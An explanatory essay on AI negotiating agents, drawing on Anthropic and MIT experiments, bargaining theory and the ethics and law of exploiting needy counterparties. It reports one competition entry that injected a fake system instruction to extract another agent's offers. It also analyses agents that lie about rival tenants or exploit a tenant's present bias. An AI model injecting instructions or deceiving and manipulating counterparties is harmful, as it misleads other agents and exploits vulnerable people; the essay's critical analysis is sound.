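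Anthropic's next market, a book exchange, tested instructions more directly. In *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books after a short chat about what each person liked to read. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. It found that the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

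*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news report, describes a book exchange involving 201 employees. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus raised the score by about six times as much. The French technology site Clubic reports a gain of 0.12 from the better model and says the considerate agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones.

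The instruction changed behaviour, but doubling the rate of one kind of concession barely changed the result. One reason may be that a book swap involves no price to push up and no way to divide a book, so a ruthless agent can only hold out for a better one.

The 0.12 is also a limited measure because the score came from Claude's own ranking of the books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A higher score therefore means that an agent got more of what it believed its principal wanted, but the principal may have gained a good deal less.

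### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) compares many more instructions, which 253 people wrote for negotiating agents in a competition studied by MIT researchers. Each agent bargained with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. All ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that had followed instructions more faithfully than others in a pilot. This early version of the study covered about 120,000 negotiations. The published version covers more than 180,000, according to the MIT Sloan press release *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

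A different model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). Warm instructions made agents express gratitude far more often, while dominant ones made them hedge less and ask more direct questions.

Warm agents reached agreement more often in all the scenarios, and they earned more points overall in the lease and job negotiations. But they got less from the deals they reached than colder agents did, and dominant agents got more. Suppose a warm agent gets $45 of $100 when it makes a deal and closes 80% of its negotiations, while a ruthless one gets $60 and closes half. The warm agent averages $36 per negotiation and the ruthless one $30. They would tie if the ruthless agent closed 60%.

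One entry, "The Art of the Deal," had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value despite its demands. Another, "Therapist 2.0," had instructions to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value.

MIT Sloan's summary of the competition, that warm agents consistently outperformed ruthless ones, goes further than the 2025 results. In the chair sale, where price was the only issue, Vaccaro and colleagues report that warm agents made more deals and had more satisfied counterparts, but they report an overall gain in points only for the other two scenarios. They also observed the warmth of the instructions rather than assigning it, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other respects.

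Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in the press release that people expect a robot to be "endlessly patient" and so think they can safely be rude to it. The walkouts contradict that belief, but only for one small model whose standard instructions included a reminder that it could leave. A developer could remove that reminder, and a ruthless agent might then do better.

The most successful entries relied heavily on techniques that bargaining theory doesn't cover. The overall winner, "NegoMate", had its agent work through its objectives, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for claiming value. "Inject+Voss" claimed the most value by sending a fake system instruction that asked the other agent to list its offers, from opening to best and final, and promised to keep the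 answer hidden. Its counterparts' ratings put it among the worst 4% of entries.

### What the three tests measure

Instructions look important in the MIT results but minor in Anthropic's, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers varied. All the MIT agents ran on the same model, so only their instructions differed, and the entrants had five days to refine their final versions. Anthropic compared its leading model with its smallest, but its instructions differed much less, at least in the book exchange, where both versions told agents to pursue their principals' interests. The ratio of 0.12 to 0.02 depends on how far apart the two models and the two instructions were. A third instruction, to refuse every book except the principal's favourite, would probably have changed the scores more, perhaps lowering them.

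All three tests measure how model quality, tone or willingness to concede affects the deals agents make. None of them varies patience or sets an agent's attitude to risk. In Project Deal, Anthropic paid everyone after the experiment, so a principal lost nothing if her agent took longer to agree. Vaccaro and colleagues counted the turns in each negotiation but did not vary how much an agent lost by taking another turn. Liang and Xu did vary the discount factors in the prompt, and the shares moved in the predicted direction, though by less than predicted.

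A patient tone is also easy to mistake for patience. In the piano sale, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should refuse anything below 90.80 dollars from a buyer whose factor is 0.9. An agent that writes "we are in no hurry" and then accepts 55 dollars sounds patient but doesn't bargain patiently. To find out whether an instruction has produced the trait, a designer could offer the agent a series of prices, note the lowest one it accepts, and repeat the test with a different discount factor. If the lowest accepted price doesn't change, she can have ordinary code decide which offers to refuse.

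### When every principal chooses a risk attitude

If designers can give an agent exactly the trait they want, the other side's designers can too, so what each principal gains depends on both choices.

In their 1979 paper *Distortion of Preferences and the Nash Theory of Bargaining*, the economists Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian analyzed bargainers who can misreport their risk attitudes. Two parties divide a sum by applying Nash's rule to the utility functions they report, and each can report risk aversion or risk neutrality, truthfully or not. Crawford and Varian showed that reporting risk neutrality is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side reports.

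As shown earlier, a party's share under Nash's rule never rises when its utility becomes more risk-averse, so it can't get a larger share by reporting risk aversion than by reporting risk neutrality.

With the piano's 100 dollars and a choice between risk neutrality and square-root utility, the results are as follows, with the seller's gain first:

| | Buyer's agent risk-neutral | Buyer's agent risk-averse |
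|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent risk-neutral | 50.00 and 50.00 | 66.67 and 33.33 |
| Seller's agent risk-averse | 33.33 and 66.67 | 50.00 and 50.00 |

Both principals choose risk-neutral agents and get 50 dollars each. If the principals are equally risk-averse, they would have received the same amounts without agents. If only the buyer is risk-averse, his agent recovers the 16.67 dollars that his risk aversion would have cost him, and the seller loses her advantage.

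Neither side gains by going past risk neutrality and choosing an agent that loves risk, so risk neutrality is a natural place for the contest to stop. If the seller's agent had a utility of x², Nash's rule, which allows gambles as deals, would pick a coin toss for the whole 100 dollars. The seller would still average 50 dollars, but she would get nothing half the time.

In Crawford and Varian's model, the bargaining rule is applied to each side's reported preferences as if they were true. An agent that haggles has no such rule to report to, so the other side has to see the agent's setting or infer it from its refusals, as with a price mandate.

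### When every principal chooses a level of patience

Patience has no such stopping place. Suppose that the seller and the buyer each have a true discount factor of 0.9 a week, and each can set an agent to 0.9 or 0.99. Both can see the settings, a coin decides who makes the first offer, and the agents agree at once, as in Rubinstein's game. The average gains, again with the seller's first, are:

| | Buyer's agent at 0.9 | Buyer's agent at 0.99 |
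|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent at 0.9 | 50.00 and 50.00 | 8.70 and 91.30 |
| Seller's agent at 0.99 | 91.30 and 8.70 | 50.00 and 50.00 |

The buyer and the seller each do better with a setting of 0.99, whatever the other chooses, so both choose it and split the surplus evenly. With only two settings available, the contest looks just like the one over risk.

But if a setting of 0.999 is also available, the seller can use it against a buyer at 0.99 and get about 91 dollars. The buyer can then switch to 0.9999 and get about 91 dollars himself. Any setting below 1 earns less than some slightly higher one.

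The reward for making an agent more patient also doesn't shrink as the agents become more patient. When offers come quickly, each side's share of the surplus is the other's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If the rates are equal and the seller cuts hers by a tenth, she gets 1/1.9 of the surplus, or about $52.60 of $100. Her share is the same whether both rates started at 1% a week or 1% a century.

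An agent set to exactly 1 takes the whole surplus from any agent set lower. If both principals choose 1, any division can again be an equilibrium. Competition therefore pushes both sides towards a setting where the theory no longer predicts how they will divide the surplus.

So far the principals have lost no money to the contest, because their agents agree at once. Suppose instead that two agents with discount factors of 0.99 take five weeks to settle on an even split. Rubinstein's game doesn't predict such a delay, but the war of attrition allows long ones. Each principal discounts the 50 dollars at their own weekly factor of 0.9, which leaves about 29.50. The lower-right cell of the table becomes 29.50 each, and the other cells stay the same.

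Each principal still does better with the patient agent, getting 91.30 dollars instead of 50 if the other side chooses 0.9, and 29.50 instead of 8.70 if the other side chooses 0.99. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both choose 0.99 and each ends up 20.50 dollars worse off than if both had chosen agents as patient as themselves.

Once the delay reaches 17 weeks, an even split is worth less than $8.70 to each principal, so a buyer who sees that the seller has already chosen 0.99 does better by choosing 0.9 and accepting the smaller share. Each side would then want to fix its setting first and make sure the other knew it.

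A marketplace could end the race by capping the patience setting. With a cap of 0.99, both sides choose 0.99, and if their agents settle promptly they split the surplus evenly. This helps the more impatient side. If the seller's true discount factor is 0.99 and the buyer's is 0.9, the seller would get 91.30 dollars if they bargained for themselves and 50 dollars through agents at the cap. She would therefore prefer a rule that made every agent match its principal, but that would be hard to enforce because nobody can easily check how soon the buyer needs a piano.

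Liang and Xu changed one side's setting at a time, so their results don't show how language models would behave in this contest. But a large advantage in patience moved the agents' shares by less than the formula predicts, which suggests that the gains from winning the contest would also be smaller than predicted.

### Reasons to stop short of the maximum

A principal can lose by making her agent much more patient than she is, even if her opponent does not do the same. The agent may hold out for a better price long after she has lost more from the delay than a better price could gain her, as in the earlier sale to a buyer who answered once a week.

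Like the agent of the woman with only one house to sell, a risk-neutral agent can expose the person it represents by gambling on a better offer when she would rather settle. This problem never arises in Crawford and Varian's model, where agreement is certain, but it does arise when neither side knows how far the other will go.

Stalled talks are another reason for restraint. As an earlier example showed, two agents far more patient than their principals can waste most of a surplus in a war of attrition. A designer who makes an agent slightly more patient than its rivals can't be sure that they will give way. The MIT walkouts suggest that an agent can also lose deals by making demands that drive the other side out of the talks.

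An agent could check with its principal before refusing a good offer. That would limit the principal's losses, but a buyer who expects her to overrule the agent has less reason to concede.

Developers are already considering how their agents should bargain. Colliander, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers press a client's case while keeping the outcome reasonable. It has also considered how often an agent should check in during a negotiation and whether to have the user sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules. Anthropic declined to comment. Such a document could state how long the user can wait and what risk of losing the deal she accepts, which would guide the agent better than an instruction to be tough.

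The agent would still need to know those things accurately. According to Anthropic, the book exchange fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. An agent can't guess that its client has rent due on Friday any more easily than it can guess her taste in novels. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest testing whether an agent has understood its client, alongside something like the licensing exams that human brokers take. A bargaining agent could be asked to estimate how much its client would give up to be paid this week instead of next month, and its estimate could be compared with her own answer.

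## Fairness of engineered patience toward people

An agent that knows its client's deadline can protect her by settling in time, but an agent on the other side can use the same deadline to get more out of her. Many people would call that unfair. Put as an argument, their complaint runs like this:

1. People are often impatient or risk-averse because they are poor or pressed for time.
2. Impatience and risk aversion reduce their share of the surplus.
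3. An agent without those traits takes what they lose.
4. It is wrong to take advantage of someone's need.
5. It is therefore wrong to send such an agent to bargain with people in need.

### A tenant and a shopper

A woman who has to leave her home at the end of the month wants to rent a flat. The landlord would accept 1,000 dollars a month and she would pay up to 1,200, so the surplus is 200 dollars a month. Each week without an agreement reduces her gain by 10%, because she has to pay for a temporary room, and his by 5%, because the flat stays empty. When offers come quickly, his share of the surplus is her rate divided by the sum of the two rates, or 10/15, and the rent is 1,133 dollars. If her rate were also 5%, they would agree on 1,100.

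If the landlord sends an agent that acts as though a week's wait cost only 1%, and the tenant expects that setting to stay fixed, his share rises to 10/11 and the rent to 1,182 dollars. Her hurry already cost her 33 dollars a month when she faced the landlord himself. The agent costs her nearly 50 dollars a month more, or 582 dollars over a year's lease. The formula probably exaggerates both monthly amounts. The Irvine students gained at most about 3% of the money at stake from patience, which here would be 6 dollars a month.

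Poverty can reduce a person's share even if his character stays the same. Suppose a piano buyer's utility is the square root of everything he owns, including his gain from the deal, and he bargains with a risk-neutral agent over 100 dollars. The Nash solution then depends on his savings:

| Buyer's savings | Agent's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 dollars | 50.03 dollars | 49.97 dollars |
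| 100 dollars | 52.32 dollars | 47.68 dollars |
| 10 dollars | 58.15 dollars | 41.85 dollars |
| Nothing | 66.67 dollars | 33.33 dollars |

The same man gets a third less if he has no savings. But not all impatience comes from need. Someone with plenty of money may simply want the piano tonight, and the complaint doesn't apply to him.

In the second case, the person has the agent. A man would pay up to 800 dollars for a sofa that a retailer would sell for 600. The retailer needs the floor space for new stock and loses 10% of its gain with each week of delay, while the man's agent bargains as if he loses only 1%. By the same formula, he pays 618 dollars. Shoppers can already get help of this kind. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* describes Muse, a free assistant from Meta that negotiates and makes phone calls. In The Business Times' *When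 AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, Muse offers to phone a columnist's internet provider and ask for the team that tries to keep departing customers.

The numbers are the same as in the tenant's case, but few people would say the shopper did anything wrong. The retailer is in a hurry because of its own stock planning, and selling one sofa cheaply does it little harm. The shopper's tactics would look much worse if the seller were a man closing his shop who had to pay his last employee on Friday. The complaint therefore depends on the seller's need, since impatience alone doesn't make the bargain unfair.

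### Whether a deal can wrong someone who gains from it

Even at 1,182 dollars the tenant pays less than the flat is worth to her. Philosophers call such cases mutually beneficial exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. It adds that using another person's weakness is not always wrong, since nobody condemns a chess player for it. Philosophers disagree about which advantages are unfair.

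How evenly the surplus is split is a poor test of fairness. If the tenant has nowhere else to go and would pay 3,000 dollars a month rather than sleep outside, the surplus is now 2,000 dollars, and at a rent of 1,182 she keeps 91% of it. An even split would raise her rent to 2,000. The encyclopedia gives the example of a lost hiker who pays 1,000 dollars for a bottle of water that saves her life. She gets nearly all the surplus, but the seller still seems to have exploited her.

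The Nash solution has the same fault because it starts from what each side would get without a deal. A traveller whose hotel room has been burgled needs cash at once and has only her phone to sell. With more time she might get 1,000 dollars for it, but the one buyer she can find will pay at most 200, and she would accept as little as 100. The Nash solution gives a price of 150, which is rational for both but doesn't look fair.

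Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped much of this debate, proposed a different standard, under which a fair price is the one a competitive market would produce if nobody was misinformed or under undue pressure. If similar flats rent for 1,100 dollars in such a market, the landlord who gets 1,182 has taken 82 too much. If flats are scarce and all rent for 1,180, he has hardly wronged the tenant, even though she gains very little.

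John Locke made a similar distinction in 1695. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because everyone there faced the same high price. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a distressed ship 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sold for 100. A landlord who advertises one rent to everybody is like the corn merchant, while an agent that bargains with each applicant separately, and gets more from the one who must move on Friday, is more like the anchor seller.

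Ruth Sample, according to Kuyumcuoğlu in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, finds Wertheimer's market standard conservative. In a city with too few flats, rents that take most of a poor tenant's income could count as fair under this standard. Sample and Jeremy Snyder instead ask whether the weaker party gains enough to meet her basic needs. This test suits housing, but it is hard to set a price for a single purchase with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pressure may not always make a price unfair. It may be fair to charge someone who forgot her lunch a little more for a sandwich, but a rescuer who demands 100,000 dollars from a drowning woman seems to wrong her.

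Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters how the need arose. Hillel Steiner thinks an unfavourable price is exploitative only if an earlier injustice explains it, so he could object on behalf of a tenant whose last landlord evicted her illegally, but not a tenant who gave notice too early. Robert Goodin thinks the source of the vulnerability is irrelevant. An example from Matt Zwolinski supports Goodin's view, since demanding everything a stranded hiker owns in return for a rescue seems wrong even if she got lost through poor planning. But if landlords could not take advantage of applicants' deadlines, applicants would have less reason to plan ahead, and their agents would have a reason to invent deadlines.

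The most direct reply to the complaint is that both sides gain. The non-worseness claim makes this precise. If the landlord may leave the flat empty, and letting it benefits both parties with their consent and harms nobody else, then letting it can't be worse than leaving it empty. Most philosophers who write on exploitation doubt this claim. One could also accept it and conclude that refusing to help people in need is worse than we usually think. In the tenant's case, however, the landlord is going to let the flat anyway. He is choosing between a rent of about 1,133 dollars and one of 1,182, and the claim covers only the choice between letting the flat and leaving it empty.

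### Hiring patience

For any single lease, a landlord who negotiates through a patient program seems comparable to one who hires a patient lawyer. If it is acceptable for a calm professional to wait until the tenant gives in, it is hard to see why it would be wrong for software to do the same.

But three hours of a lawyer's time at 200 dollars an hour would cost the landlord more than the 582 dollars he could gain, while an agent that costs cents can do the same work for every flat he owns. Tenants and other people with small deals have so far had some protection because pressing them hard was rarely worth a professional's time, and cheap agents remove that protection.

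Cheap agents could also help the tenant, who could never have afforded the lawyer either. If her own agent also discounts the future at 1% a week, and the landlord's side expects it to hold out, the rent falls back to 1,100 dollars. However, she still has to pay for her temporary room while the agent waits. If the two agents take five weeks to settle on 1,100, the delay reduces her gain of 100 dollars a month to the equivalent of 61. That is far better than the 18 she would get by facing the landlord's agent without an agent of her own, but a little worse than the 67 she would have got at once from the landlord in person.

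The quality of the tenant's agent matters too. NDTV Profit reports that Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT negotiation study, told the *Financial Times* that such tools could help people who can't afford a professional negotiator but could widen the gap if the best ones go mainly to the rich. Anthropic's office market gives some idea of the size of that gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the average price was $24.18 when a strong selling agent faced a weak buying agent, compared with $18.63 when both were strong. People with weaker agents rated their deals just as fair as others did, so a tenant might never find out that she needed a better agent.

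### Waiting, lying and targeting a bias

The landlord's agent could raise the tenant's rent in three quite different ways.

It could simply wait. It tells her nothing false and would treat any applicant the same way, although the hurried ones pay more.

The agent could invent a rival tenant. Suppose the landlord bargains at his own rate of 5%, but his agent falsely convinces the tenant that there is a 20% chance each week that somebody else will take the flat on equally good terms. Her rate rises from 10% to 30% while his stays at 5%, so he gets 30/35 of the surplus and the rent is 1,171 dollars. The lie adds 38 dollars a month, somewhat less than real patience did, but it is worse because she accepts the price on the basis of a false belief that the agent created.

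The agent could also look for a weakness and design an offer around it. If it finds out that the tenant is present-biased and gives later payments only 70% weight, it can offer her the first month free. In exchange for a free month worth 1,100 dollars, she would accept paying up to 143 dollars more in each of the next eleven months, 1,571 in total. Someone without the bias would accept at most 100 dollars more a month. Unlike the lie, the offer contains nothing false, but the agent chose it expecting her to misjudge it.

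Benjamin Ferguson argues that an unfair gain becomes exploitation when the person who gets it believes, or ought to believe, that it wrongs the other side. Without that condition, he thinks, nearly every transaction would count as exploitation, often with no way to tell which party had gained too much. A landlord who tells his AI agent to take its time may know nothing about the applicants. If he tells it to find out when each of them must move and to raise the price accordingly, he can't plead ignorance. A developer whose agent does this without being told is in a similar position once testing has revealed the behavior.

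### Refusing low offers

People sometimes refuse offers that would leave them better off, which limits what an agent can extract from them. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse offers of less than 40% of the money, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game*.

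People seem to refuse unfair offers largely to deny the proposer his gain. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, players refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game, but only 6.5% when the proposer kept his share even if they refused.

This protection is weaker when more money is at stake. In a small experiment, *Money talks*, players refused 56% of offers of a fifth of the money when the sums were small and 38% when they were larger. They refused 5% of even splits. At those rates, a proposer who tries to keep 80 of 100 dollars averages $35.20 at the lower stakes and $49.60 at the higher ones, while one who offers half averages $47.50. The greedy offer therefore earns slightly more than an even split once the sum is large enough. A tenant who may have nowhere to sleep has far more at stake than a player in a laboratory, so she is much less free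 to refuse. She also can't see that she is getting 9% of the surplus, because she doesn't know the landlord's lowest price.

Older experiments give mixed evidence on whether people treat machines differently. Players in *Money talks* refused 34% of offers from people and 18% of offers from computers. In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, however, players accepted 53% of the computer's offers and 52% of those from people. If people refuse in order to punish someone, they have less reason to refuse a computer that keeps the money for nobody than an agent that keeps it for a landlord.

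Recent studies of language models point the other way. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, cite two 2025 studies in which people were more willing to refuse unfair offers from AI than from a person. In their own experiment, about 1,500 Americans rated how socially appropriate it would be to refuse various divisions. Overall, participants judged it more appropriate to refuse a model's offers than a person's, but the difference came from offers that gave the responder more than half, with no reliable difference for low offers. They also judged refusals by a model acting for a person about as appropriate as the person's own, so a tenant needn't expect more disapproval for letting her agent refuse than for refusing herself.

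People also offer machines less. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 Americans divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two could agree and leave out the third. All the players were people, but the screen labelled each opponent as human or AI. When a player labelled human faced one opponent with each label, the average opening offer was 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. Players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round in the mixed groups, mostly because they got worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap was almost the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, though the data can't rule out a small difference. Such a penalty would reduce the landlord's advantage, but it would also hurt a tenant who sends an agent to bargain with a human landlord.

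### The law in late 2026

Existing law covers lies and some forms of targeting much better than it covers patience. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using an undisclosed bot online to deceive people into a purchase or sale. Neither law limits how long an agent may hold out or what price it may get.

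EU rules on unfair commercial practices forbid traders from rushing consumers by falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon. They also restrict how traders can use a misfortune they know about, if it is serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Inventing a rival for the flat could well break these rules, but offering the first month free probably would not. The rules protect consumers against businesses, so they would not protect a retailer whose customer used a patient agent.

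The AI Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This ban comes closest to addressing the complaint about need. A court would have to decide whether an extra 582 dollars a year is significant harm and whether holding out for a high rent distorts anyone's behaviour.

American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, which usually means that one party had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. A rent of 1,182 dollars where similar flats cost 1,100 would be very unlikely to qualify. If the agent did break a rule, Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* raises the question of whether the organisation that deployed it, the AI provider or whoever wrote its instructions should be responsible.

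### Anthropic's negotiating norms

The *Financial Times* reported Anthropic's consultation with law firms in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit, the company is examining what it calls "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. One question is how to judge whether another AI system is reliable without becoming more and more suspicious of it.

Anthropic has considered a signed digital document that would let others verify the user's instructions. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares it with the mandate in French law, under which a person acting for another may not exceed the powers she received. Colliander adds that Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client.

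Most of these ideas protect the agent's own client. A signed document could even hurt the tenant. She may now doubt that the landlord's agent will refuse 1,150 dollars, and that doubt helps keep the rent down. If she could verify that its instructions forbid anything below 1,180, she would have the kind of proof that makes a firm mandate effective. A norm that protected her would have to cover how the agent may treat her, including whether it may ask about her deadline or invent other applicants. It is unclear from the press accounts whether Anthropic's norms would go that far.

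The company said in April that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". That is true of rules written specifically for such agents, but the general law on deception still applies to a landlord who uses one.

### Remedies

The tenant's case can be used to compare some of the remedies:

| Circumstances | Monthly rent |
|---|---|
| The landlord bargains for himself | 1,133 dollars |
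| His agent acts on 1% a week | 1,182 dollars |
| Same agent, and both sides must wait equally long before replying | 1,182 dollars |
| Same agent, and a loan halves the tenant's cost of waiting | 1,167 dollars |
| Same agent, and the talks have a 10% chance each week of closing for good | 1,129 dollars |
| Same agent, and the tenant's agent also acts on 1% | 1,100 dollars |

A duty to disclose that the landlord's negotiator is an AI could raise or lower the rent. The tenant might offer an AI less, as the players in the group experiment did, or she might concede sooner because she thinks it will never give in. In the earlier war of attrition between equally patient parties, an ordinary seller's gain rose from 30 dollars to 63.30 when the other side's belief that the agent was obstinate rose from 5% to 30%. Knowing how long the flat had been empty would help the tenant more. If she knew that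 the vacancy was costing the landlord money and that he could overrule his agent, she would have reason to hold out for a rent nearer 1,133.

A cooling-off period works against present bias if it also delays the tempting benefit, such as a free month. It does little for someone with a real deadline, such as a tenant who needs a flat on Friday and can't spend two weeks reconsidering. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases but excludes residential leases. The right to withdraw also helps a shopper bargain, because his agent can buy a sofa today and spend two weeks looking for a cheaper one, with the first deal as its outside option.

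Minimum reply times deal only with speed. They would matter if each minute of haggling caused a loss, as when an agent that countered in one second took 98.36 of 100 dollars from a buyer who needed sixty seconds. But the tenant's loss comes from weeks without a home, and slower replies can add to it. If every reply had to wait a day, ten refusals would reduce her gain by about 13%.

A fixed cap on rounds gives nearly everything to whoever makes the last offer, so a landlord who could choose the cap would choose one that gave his agent the last offer. Closing the talks at random avoids this and brings the rent down to 1,129 dollars by making waiting risky for both sides. But the calculation treats both as risk-neutral. If the talks do close, the landlord looks for another applicant, while the tenant may have nowhere to live. Her fear of that could cost her more in rent than the random closing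 saves her, so the rule suits the sofa sale better than the lease.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Allen Wood's warning that banning exploitative deals can leave vulnerable people worse off than being exploited. Another option is to reduce the vulnerability itself. A loan for the temporary room does this, but it saves the tenant only 15 dollars a month against such a patient agent, compared with 33 against the landlord in person. Such help works better when the other side also loses something by waiting.

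Giving each side an agent does best in the table, provided the agents are equally good, settle promptly and each believe the other is patient. A single neutral program could set the rent instead, which would remove the contest. But it would need to know both parties' true limits, which each has a reason to misstate. If it split the surplus evenly, it would also charge a desperate tenant more than a comfortable one.

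Requiring the landlord to ask every applicant for the same rent would follow Locke's distinction more closely, since the price could no longer depend on one person's deadline. Suppose he has many flats and one applicant for each. Hurried applicants would pay 1,182 dollars a month and the others no more than 1,100. At 1,100 he gains 100 dollars a month on every flat. At 1,182 he gains 182 dollars, but only on the flats he lets to hurried applicants. He does better with the lower rent unless more than 55% of applicants are in a hurry. In a building that houses mostly people with nowhere else to go, he would therefore charge everyone the higher rent.
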